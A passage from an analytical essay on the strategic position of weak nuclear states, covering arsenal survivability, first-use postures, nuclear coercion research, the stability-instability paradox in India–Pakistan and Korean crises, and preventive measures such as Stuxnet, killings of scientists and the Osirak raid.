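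Submarines are harder to judge because governments keep the facts secret. Lieber and Press relied on evidence from the Cold War, when for some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. As Ludvik says, this evidence shows how vulnerable submarines once were and could be again, but not how vulnerable they are now. Few weak states could afford a quiet missile submarine anyway.

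Ludvik points out that it has always been doubtful whether small arsenals could survive an attack, and that stronger enemies have contemplated one. In 1969, for instance, Soviet officials sounded out the American reaction to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Yet no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in such a strike. Ludvik gives much of the credit to conventional deterrence, along with alliances, norms and geography. If he is right, small arsenals have been safer than a purely technical analysis implies, but partly for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, so a weak state without a large army or an ally cannot count on the same protection.

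He also finds that governments considering such attacks have strongly preferred conventional weapons. Conventional missiles are now accurate enough to threaten even silos, so a future attacker might not have to be the first to use nuclear weapons, which removes one of the older reasons for restraint.

### Threatening to use nuclear weapons first

A state that might lose its weapons to a first strike, and its war to a stronger army, has good reason to fire early. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, studied how states in this position organise their forces in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). He looked at nuclear powers other than the two superpowers and sorted them by "posture", meaning the weapons they deploy, who controls them and when they threaten to use them:

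- In a catalytic posture, a state hints that it will reveal or ready its weapons, in order to alarm a stronger friend into stepping in. Narang puts Israel before the 1990s, South Africa, and Pakistan in the 1980s here.
- In an assured retaliation posture, a state protects its weapons so that it can answer a nuclear attack. His examples are China and India.
- In an asymmetric escalation posture, a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional attack. France did this during the Cold War, and Pakistan has done it since 1998.

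The catalytic posture works by alarming a patron into stepping in, so it is useless to a state without one. Narang expects such a state to choose asymmetric escalation if it also has a stronger enemy nearby. He compared how often opponents started and escalated armed disputes with states in each posture, and found that only asymmetric escalation did much to deter conventional attacks.

That finding goes against the idea that merely owning a bomb is enough, and it fits the calculation above, since a believable threat of first use raises *q* for attacks short of invasion. But it is based on just two countries. France also had NATO's backing, so the evidence comes mostly from Pakistan, whose main opponent is a neighbour and not a distant superpower. The posture may also encourage a state that adopts it to start smaller fights.

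Because the United States is far from North Korea, it would need ports and airfields in the region to invade, and North Korea could attack these with nuclear weapons early in a war. North Korea's long-range missiles are meant to deter the United States from destroying the country in response. *North Korea's ICBM* (Panda and Narang, 2017) discusses North Korea's test on 4 July 2017 of a ballistic missile able to reach parts of the United States. Narang argued that year that North Korea could rationally use shorter-range weapons first and hold its long-range ones in reserve to deter retaliation against the whole country.

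This strategy is hard to carry out with a small force. If only 10 of 50 weapons can reach the American mainland, then *n* for the reserve is 10, and with *s* at 10 percent the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent instead of over 99. The Americans would also have just lost a base or a port, and would know that the remaining missiles were meant for their cities. Lieber and Press expect nuclear use during conventional wars to become harder to deter, and Ludvik quotes their view that an opponent's threat to escalate in such a war could create a powerful temptation to disarm that opponent. The weaker state's plan to escalate and the American plan to disarm it each give the other side a reason to act sooner.

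### Who can give the order

A threat of first use also has to remain credible if the leader who would carry it out is attacked. Leaders usually handle this through delegation, letting lower commanders fire if they lose contact or see certain signs of attack. Delegation lowers *f*, the chance that one attack keeps every weapon from being fired, but it also increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war.

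If 20 crews can each fire on their own, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so by mistake or without permission during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The 1 percent is illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. The calculation also assumes that crews fail independently, but a false report of the leader's death could reach all of them at once. Rich nuclear powers try to reduce the danger with electronic locks, early-warning satellites and backup communications. A poor state has fewer of these and less time to check a report, so it may have to choose between a deterrent that an enemy can easily disable and one that its own crews could easily fire by mistake or without permission.

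North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. Whether its forces could or would do this is unknown. If the threat is believable, it makes killing the leadership a much less attractive way to disarm the country. It also creates a risk in smaller wars. Modern air campaigns usually begin with strikes on radars and communications, so a dominant state planning a limited attack could hit something its opponent sees as part of the nuclear command system.

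### Whether the bomb gives its owner leverage

Even if a few nuclear weapons can keep an invader out, they may not help a state win concessions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger could seize what it is demanding, or if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for conquering territory, and using them would do the challenger severe harm. Their argument contradicts the common view, described in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, that nuclear weapons give leverage in a crisis even when nobody mentions them.

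Sechser and Fuhrmann's data cover 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In their main test, a threat succeeded only if the target gave in to every demand. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their 2017 book, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and states without nuclear weapons 32 percent. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not, the success rate was 16 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann also ran regressions that counted partial success.

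These numbers support the claim that nuclear weapons bring no clear advantage in coercion, but they do not show that the weapons make coercion less effective. The nuclear-armed states succeeded 10 times, and their 20 percent success rate implies that they made about 50 threats. Six more successes would have closed the gap, and with groups this small, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

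Comparing success rates is also a problem because governments choose which demands to make, and a state that feels strong may ask for more. Suppose nuclear-armed states make ten demands for a province and get two, while other states make ten demands for the release of a captured ship and get three. The nuclear-armed states have the lower success rate but have won far more. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of the book, the reviewers raised a related worry, that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons in the first place. One of them, Kyle Beardsley, also questioned how the book identifies the "challenger" in a crisis. In his example, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States was demanding that Soviet missiles leave Cuba, but one could equally say that the Soviet Union began the challenge by sending them.

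Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest over who will run the greater risk of war. He argues that the side with more weapons expects to suffer less in a war, so it will tolerate more risk, and the other side is more likely to back down. His data consist of 52 "crisis dyads", each pairing one state with an opponent, both nuclear-armed, and he counts a state as winning if it achieved its basic goals. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely to win. Taken literally, this would mean that inferior states won fewer than one crisis in ten.

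If Kroenig is right, a small arsenal does not put its owner on equal terms with a dominant state. It could still deter an invasion, but in a crisis over anything less, its owner would usually have to give way. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that his result did not hold up under other reasonable codings and models. What mattered in their analysis was a second-strike capability. That would be better for weak states, but only those that can protect their weapons from attack.

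The two original findings conflict less than they appear to. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear-armed challengers with all others and asked whether the target gave in completely. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states, and a state in his data can win by defending what it already has. Nuclear superiority might therefore help a state stand firm in a crisis without helping it extract concessions. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises follow different logics, so it is unsurprising that results change with the cases and codings a researcher chooses.

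Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of this debate have neglected how states come to be in a crisis. A government that sees a confrontation coming will usually back out if it expects to lose. Those that stay tend to be well matched, and the size of their arsenals doesn't predict which will win. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target can't back out beforehand, so a large nuclear advantage should count for more. An earlier version of the work, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30 percent of the time. The tendency to back out suggests that a weak state's bomb may protect it partly by discouraging confrontations, which then never appear in the data.

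Better statistics probably cannot settle these questions because there are so few cases. Kroenig's 52 dyads come from only about 20 crises, and each pair of states appears twice, once from each side. A Stimson Center essay on his later book argues that any conclusion about the nuclear balance rests on a few key cases, which do not include the conflicts in Congo and Angola. Both data sets also end in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Their closest precedents for a small arsenal facing a superpower are China's confrontations with the Soviet Union in 1969 and with the United States over Taiwan in 1995–96, but China could also rely on its enormous army and territory.

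## Limited war and provocation under a weak state's nuclear cover

If nuclear weapons make all-out war between two states too dangerous, smaller wars between them may become safer to start. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, described it in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*, arguing that a more stable nuclear balance makes the balance at lower levels of violence less stable. Jervis developed the argument in the 1980s but doubted its conclusion. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) points out that he thought an attacker could never be sure the situation would stay under control.

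### Two opposite reasons to start a small war

The paradox originally concerned a strong attacker. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan’s Unstable Peace*, traces it to Cold War Europe, where the United States threatened to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, that threat became hard to believe. Most analysts then thought the Soviet army was stronger than NATO's, so a low risk of nuclear war favoured Moscow. NATO raised the risk by stationing American troops and short-range nuclear weapons in the path of an invasion.

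A weak state that provokes a stronger one needs the opposite conditions, in which a conventional war could turn nuclear. If India were sure that a war with Pakistan would stay conventional, it could answer any Pakistani attack with its whole army. Kapur argues that Pakistan can provoke India only because escalation is possible. A small attack probably won't start a nuclear war, but a full-scale Indian reply might. The danger also draws in outside governments, which might mediate over Kashmir, the territory both countries claim, and win Pakistan a better settlement than it could get alone.

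A short calculation shows the difference. Let *e* be the chance that a full-scale conventional war turns nuclear, *D* the damage the stronger state would then suffer, and *V* what it would gain by answering a provocation with full-scale war instead of a limited reply. It holds back if

*e* × *D* > *V*.

In Snyder's case *e* is close to zero, so the state with the better army can attack. In Kapur's case *e* is high enough to restrain that state, but the original small attack is still unlikely to lead straight to nuclear war. If that risk rose, even a small attack would be too dangerous, so provocation makes sense only in a middle range of danger.

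Political scientist Robert Powell built a similar trade-off into a formal model in 2015, in which using more conventional force makes a state more likely to win but also raises the risk of nuclear war. Bailo and Goldsmith draw two predictions from the model. A weak challenger that cares more about the issue than its opponent does will use more force than it would if neither side had nuclear weapons. A strong challenger that cares less than its opponent will use less force as the risk of nuclear war grows.

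Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds in another model that nuclear instability makes conventional war much less likely, which supports Snyder. This need not contradict Kapur, because Trager uses "instability" to mean that one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, while Kapur means only that a full-scale war might turn nuclear.

### Kargil

India and Pakistan could both assemble nuclear weapons by about 1990, and both tested them in May 1998. The table compares three of their later confrontations with two North Korean attacks in 2010.

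| Crisis | Provocation | Reply | Deaths | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized Indian-held heights in Kashmir | India fought to retake them without crossing the Line of Control | Over 1,000 in battle | Pakistan withdrew in July under an American-brokered arrangement |
| India–Pakistan, February 2019 | A suicide bomber attacked Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama on 14 February | India bombed a site near Balakot in Pakistan on 26 February; Pakistan launched air strikes the next day | 40 in the bombing, few in the air clashes | Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot on 1 March |
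| India–Pakistan, May 2025 | Gunmen attacked tourists near Pahalgam on 22 April | India struck nine sites on 7 May; both sides then used missiles, drones and aircraft | 26 in the attack, then over 70 by official counts | Ceasefire on 10 May |
| *Cheonan*, 26 March 2010 | A torpedo sank a South Korean warship | South Korea cut off most trade with the North | 46 | No military reply |
| Yeonpyeong, 23 November 2010 | North Korea shelled a South Korean island | South Korean artillery fired back | 4 South Koreans; Northern losses unknown | The shelling stopped the same day |

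At Kargil, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. Kapur's best evidence that the bomb made Pakistan bolder comes from his interviews. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, told him that the growing ability to ward off an Indian attack "may have led to the conclusion" that a small insurgency could draw attention to Kashmir. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said Pakistan felt "more confident" after openly becoming a nuclear power.

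Bailo and Goldsmith object that Bhutto's description of a deterrent does not amount to admitting that it made Pakistan more aggressive, and that she was out of office in 1999. This is a fair reply to the remark they quote from a later article by Kapur, but she went further in what she told him in August 2004, which he quoted in his 2005 article. She was also prime minister in 1989, about when Pakistan began to back the insurgency. But Pakistan had gone to war over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965 without nuclear weapons, so the bomb cannot explain why it wanted the territory. At most, it explains why Pakistan thought it could try again against a much stronger army.

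India's reply was limited. In 1965 it had answered a Pakistani attack on Kashmir by invading Pakistan elsewhere. In 1999 it increased its force around Kargil from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 but kept the fighting in that sector. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for the absence of full-scale war, and Šumit Ganguly, a specialist on South Asia, agrees. India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, gave Kapur a different reason: political leaders wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. The two explanations are hard to separate, since foreign governments cared so much about Indian restraint partly because both countries had nuclear weapons.

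Pakistan had hoped for outside help, but the United States stepped in to get Pakistani troops out, and President Clinton offered only to take a "personal interest" in efforts to resolve the Kashmir dispute. Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers and was left diplomatically isolated. Tension between its army and its government contributed to a military coup that October. Kapur's mechanism may explain why Pakistan's leaders took the risk, but they were wrong about how others would respond.

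### The crises of 2019 and May 2025

After Kargil, many Indian officials decided that Pakistan had been exaggerating the nuclear danger. One senior officer told Kapur that policymakers had come to believe Pakistan "will not use nuclear weapons until it is half gone". George Fernandes, a former defence minister, said that India might lose part of its population in a nuclear exchange, whereas Pakistan might be wiped out. These officials had lowered their estimate of *e* in the calculation above, which made a larger conventional reply look safer.

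India's later replies fit this change. In 2019 its aircraft bombed undisputed Pakistani territory for the first time since the war of 1971. In 2025 it hit more targets, including an air base in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said afterwards that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". The larger replies also led to Indian losses. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter in 2019, and India admitted losing an unspecified number of aircraft in 2025.

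It is harder to say whether nuclear weapons caused the original attacks. A militant group based in Pakistan claimed the Pulwama bombing, and India blamed Pakistan for the Pahalgam shootings. Pakistan denied involvement in both. If its security services helped, Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have made them less afraid of retaliation. If they did not, the crises are little evidence that nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder, because the attackers controlled no nuclear weapons and may even have wanted a war.

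The limits on the fighting are clearer. India used aircraft, missiles and drones but did not invade. Fear of nuclear war is an obvious reason, but not the only one. By Kapur's 2005 figures, India would have needed about six weeks to build up an advantage of 28 divisions to 21, so a ground war offered no quick victory.

In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park argues that the conflicts of 2025 show nuclear weapons enabling limited conventional attacks. In May 2025, this described India, the stronger state, at least as well as Pakistan. India carried out its largest strikes on Pakistan in decades, apparently confident that they would not lead to nuclear war. That is much closer to Snyder's original paradox than to Kapur's mechanism.

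Outsiders were again involved. President Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it, while India, which has long rejected any outside role in Kashmir, said the two armies had arranged it directly. Pakistan may have gained some diplomatic attention, but it got no settlement of the Kashmir dispute.

### The *Cheonan* and Yeonpyeong

An international investigation concluded that a North Korean torpedo sank the *Cheonan*, which North Korea denies. Eight months after the sinking, North Korean artillery killed two marines and two civilians on Yeonpyeong, an island near the disputed sea border, during a South Korean firing exercise.

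North Korea had tested two nuclear devices, in 2006 and 2009, before its attacks of 2010, but it's doubtful that nuclear weapons made it bolder. The attacks look like a continuation of what it did before it had any, which Bailo and Goldsmith list. In 1968 it seized an American intelligence ship, in 1969 it shot down an American aircraft and killed 31 people, and in 1987 its agents blew up a South Korean airliner with 115 people on board. It also tried several times to assassinate South Korean presidents.

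Nuclear weapons may have done more to limit South Korea's reply to the shelling, but North Korea's conventional artillery is at least as good an explanation. It could bombard the area around Seoul, and nobody knew whether North Korea could deliver a nuclear weapon. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that South Korea had first planned a heavier response, with aircraft as well as artillery, and that American leaders spent days on the telephone urging restraint. They feared escalation on the peninsula, which had been a danger for decades before North Korea's first nuclear test.

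### What the statistics can settle

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested for the paradox using data on pairs of states. He found that when both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell sharply but risk-taking in smaller disputes increased, as Snyder's argument predicts.

Bell and Miller (2015) reran the analysis in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found neither effect. The earlier result implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but in a summary of their work, Bell and Miller (2013) say a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. They add that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other. For example, most are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be terribly destructive anyway.

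The increase in small disputes disappeared once the analysis accounted for how often each pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. Suppose two rivals clash every other year, both before and after they build nuclear weapons. Comparing them with a peaceful pair, such as Botswana and Costa Rica, would make it seem that nuclear weapons caused the clashes, even though the rivals fight no more often than before.

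A few pairs also dominate the totals. Bailo and Goldsmith's figures for 1954 to 2010 cover 44 nuclear-armed pairs, 25 of which had no recorded conflict. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of the group's conflict. A government can therefore learn little about its own situation from an average across such different pairs.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison by matching each nuclear pair with a "synthetic" pair, a combination of other pairs with a similar history of conflict up to the date when both states had the bomb. They then checked whether the real pair became more violent than the synthetic one. India and Pakistan became more violent than their synthetic pair after 1990, but China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States after 2006.

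The result for India and Pakistan is weaker than it looks. Egypt and Israel make up more than half of the synthetic pair, and they signed a peace treaty in 1979, so the pair would be expected to stay calm after 1990. The insurgency in Kashmir, which began in the late 1980s for largely local reasons, including rigged elections and Indian misrule, would probably have raised tensions even without nuclear weapons.

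Newer studies have not settled the matter. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, say that earlier work overlooked indirect conflict, and find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This matters for Pakistan, whose usual method has been to support militants. Bell and Miller also found that nuclear-armed states have more small disputes with states that lack the bomb, mostly with new opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyses their data and finds that this result depends on questionable statistical assumptions. Its more robust finding is that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state.

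### When the stronger side is the dominant state

A weak state cannot seize American territory the way Pakistan seized Indian-held positions at Kargil. It usually has no claim to such territory and no army that could reach it, so it directs its provocations at nearby American allies and bases. It also has fewer outside powers to turn to. Pakistan could hope that the United States would restrain India, but a state that provokes the United States has to rely on China or Russia, or on American fears of a wider war.

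Powell thought his prediction about weak but determined challengers applied to a confrontation between the United States and a state such as North Korea. Bailo and Goldsmith's result for that pair is only weak evidence against the prediction, because their data include just four years after North Korea's first test. Their measure also leaves out South Korean deaths, so the year of the *Cheonan* sinking scores only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Leaving out attacks on the dominant state's allies means missing most of what a bolder North Korea could do.

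Snyder's version of the paradox favours the dominant state. If Washington is confident that its opponent will use nuclear weapons only to prevent invasion or overthrow, it can use its conventional superiority for anything less. Despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons, the United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes on its territory between 2004 and 2018, though the Pakistani government quietly consented to some of them. The United States also sent commandos into Pakistan to kill Osama bin Laden in May 2011 without telling that government first. Monteiro still counts Pakistan as a major power because his definition concerns all-out war, not raids.

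The United States has not bombed North Korea since the North's first nuclear test, but it didn't in the five decades before the test either. North Korea's leaders might also mistake a raid for the start of an invasion. Leaders of a country that receives American aid, as Pakistan did, are less likely to make that mistake.

A weak state could try to deter raids by threatening to use nuclear weapons early, but that would give the dominant state more reason to destroy those weapons first. Otherwise it needs conventional forces that can shoot down aircraft or retaliate in kind. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, both spent enormous sums on conventional forces during the Cold War despite their nuclear arsenals. A poor state that cuts its army to pay for a bomb may therefore become safer from invasion but more exposed to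 limited attacks.

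## Preventive war, sabotage, assassination and interdiction

A state that is still building nuclear weapons can't yet use them to deter an attack, so its enemies have a reason to act before it finishes. Strategists call a war begun for this reason preventive, to distinguish it from a pre-emptive war, which is begun because an attack is imminent. Governments can also slow a programme by means short of war, such as seizing its supplies, sabotaging its machines or killing the people who work on it.

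### When an attack pays

Political scientists often explain preventive war by economic growth, with a declining state attacking a rising one before it is too late. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and fast shifts in power come instead from military investments, which governments choose to make. If an enemy can perfectly observe a weak state's decision to build nuclear weapons, the threat of attack is enough to prevent the programme, and there is no war. If the weak state can hide the programme, it may hope to finish a bomb before its enemy can react. The enemy knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

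As before, let *W* be what a preventive war would cost the dominant state and *L* what it would lose if its opponent got the bomb. Let *p* be the chance that the opponent is really building one. An attack pays if

*p* × *L* > *W*.

Suppose *L* is 100 and *W* is 20, so that war is worthwhile if *p* is above 20 percent. Imagine 1,000 governments on bad terms with the dominant state, 100 of which are secretly building a bomb. Without further information, *p* is 10 percent for each government, and the dominant state attacks none of them. Now suppose its spies report suspicious purchases by 80 of the 100 builders, but also by 180 of the 900 innocent governments. For a government named in a report, *p* is 80 out of 260, or about 31 percent, so war is worthwhile. A dominant state that acted on every report would fight 80 wars against governments that were building a bomb and 180 against governments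 that were not, and it would miss the other 20 builders.

Each of those wars looks worthwhile in advance, so the mistakes come from poor information rather than recklessness. If inspections cut the false reports from 180 to 20, four-fifths of the wars would be against real programmes.

Another kind of uncertainty, about how much power will shift, makes war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that existing models predict too many wars because they assume that states know the size of the shift, when states have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. This may partly explain why attacks are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb, and finds others on which governments seriously considered it. The decision seems to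 depend more on *L* than on *W*. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* finds that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation does much to deter attackers. States are more likely to strike if they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

### Cheaper measures than war

A measure short of war removes only part of the expected loss, but it costs less. If *d* is the share of the loss it removes and *C* is its cost to the attacker, it is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *C*. In the example above, suppose that sabotage removes a tenth of the loss and costs 0.5, mostly in the risk of getting caught. It is worthwhile when *p* is above 5 percent, so the dominant state would sabotage all 1,000 governments without waiting for a report on any of them. An attacker therefore needs much less evidence for a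 low-cost, deniable measure than for a war.

| Measure | Examples | Violence | Deniability | What it can delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing exports | *BBC China*, 2003 | None | Seldom needed | Whatever the state can't make itself |
| Cyber sabotage | Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Broken machines | High at first | Production, until replacements arrive |
| Killing scientists | Iran, 2010–20 | A few deaths at a time | Formal denial or silence, which few people believe | Work that depends on rare expertise |
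| Air strikes | Iraq, 1981; Syria, 2007 | Destroyed buildings and some deaths | Low | Work at large, fixed sites |

In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted a German-owned freighter, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed containers of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network, had the parts made at a factory in Malaysia to sell to Libya. The authorities missed one more container, which reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had renounced its programme.

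Seizing a shipment of parts does more harm to a state like Libya, which could not make them itself, than to one with its own factories. It can also expose the supplier, whose other customers then lose a source. The seizure of Libya's shipment did not start its negotiations with Britain and the United States, which had begun seven months earlier, but it made the nuclear programme harder to deny.

Destroying equipment before delivery is a more violent way to interrupt supply. In April 1979 intruders blew up reactor parts bound for Iraq at a factory near Toulon in southern France. According to Time's *Attack*, the French suspected Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the damage delayed delivery by two years. Iraq waited for the repairs and then received the reactor.

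### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, international inspectors counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and by the following February Iran had taken about 1,000 out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that these machines had broken and suggested Stuxnet as a possible cause.

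They were cautious because this model, the IR-1, often broke on its own. But more broke in a short time than expected, and the timing fitted an Iranian admission. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, who had headed Iran's atomic agency, as saying that "Westerners sent a virus" to the country's nuclear sites. It is less clear whether Stuxnet also caused a halt in enrichment at Natanz in November 2010, which Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called mysterious.

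Albright's group, the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, published a fuller assessment in February 2011. It judged the worm's effect "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The worm slowed the plant's growth in 2010 but did not delay the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium.

Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's expansion by some months, and there is little sign that it did lasting harm. The Iran Times reported that the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all. Iran had already deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. On those figures, replacing the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed would have used between a fifth and a half of the remaining materials. But by late 2013 Iran had installed about 18,000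 IR-1s, so either the institute's estimate was too low or Iran had found more materials.

### Killing scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists and engineers whom news reports linked to the nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived an attack in November 2010, and Iran put him in charge of its atomic agency three months later. On 27 November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence considered the head of Iran's former weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility at the time.

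Iraq had lost people in a similar way. Yahia El-Meshad, an Egyptian-born engineer with a leading role in Iraq's programme, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel in June 1980, and the police arrested no one at the time. A US National Security Archive account, reprinted in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), says Israel killed a leading scientist that year. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* says only that Israeli agents may have killed El-Meshad, and may have killed two Iraqi engineers as well.

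A killing delays a programme only if the victim had knowledge or skills that colleagues cannot replace. That is most likely early on, when a handful of people hold most of the expertise. Fakhrizadeh had managed weapons work for years, but his teams had written down much of what they learned, as Israel knew from the files its agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Killings can also frighten people away from the work. Time reported that French sources believed Israelis had warned French scientists and technicians to stay out of Iraq.

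Iran's reaction to Fakhrizadeh's death suggests killings can also speed up a programme. Within days, its parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and threatening to restrict inspections. Conservatives had introduced the bill months before, and Iran was already exceeding the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal because the United States had left the deal. The killing helped a policy that already had powerful supporters. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, days after sabotage at Natanz.

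Killing a weapons scientist outside a war is almost certainly illegal. Human rights law allows a state to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. A scientist who may finish a weapon in five years poses no such threat, however dangerous the weapon. Sending agents to kill someone abroad also violates the other country's sovereignty. In wartime, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross says that designing weapons generally does not count as taking a direct part, although some of the experts it consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War.

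Defenders of the killings argue that someone who knowingly helps to build a weapon of mass destruction is not an innocent bystander, and that one death is better than an air raid or a war. But the victim gets no trial or other chance to answer the evidence, which is as likely to be wrong about a person as about a government. Some scientists also have no real choice. Saddam Hussein imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979 and later brought him back to run the weapons programme. Iran could also use the defenders' argument to justify killing weapons scientists in Israel or the United States.

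### Osirak and its effect on Iraq

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was about to start operating. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in 1991, thanked the pilots for making that year's war with Iraq easier.

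To claim that an attack delayed a state's bomb is to compare when the state got the bomb, or would have got it, after the attack with when it would have got it without the attack. Normally only the date after the attack can be observed. For Iraq neither date can be, because the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced vary widely. Reiter collects several, including one by Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article he considers the best defence of the raid. A weapon needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, and only a sophisticated design would work with that little.

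| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi officials | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2½ months |

All these figures depend on nobody stopping Iraq, which is doubtful. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and international inspectors visited. Reiter says Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one bomb. It would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and its French supplier would have noticed. France could then have cut off the fuel. Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, but some French technicians stayed, and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

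After the raid, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while it worked on a weapon elsewhere. The evidence that the programme grew is much stronger than the evidence for how much it grew. According to Reiter, it went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase. Reiter's figures come from Jafar and Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist. Former colleagues and inspectors accused Hamza of exaggeration.

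Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid set off a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She described Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in an article from USC Dornsife). Reiter, by contrast, says that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems stronger, because the evidence for that order comes from Hamza's memoir, and an order alone would not show that Iraq had an organised programme.

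The slower route was uranium enrichment. Tamsett argues that Iraq's failure to finish a bomb by 1991 shows that the raid worked. Reiter replies that Iraq had not yet solved several weapon design problems by then, which it would have faced with either uranium or plutonium. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

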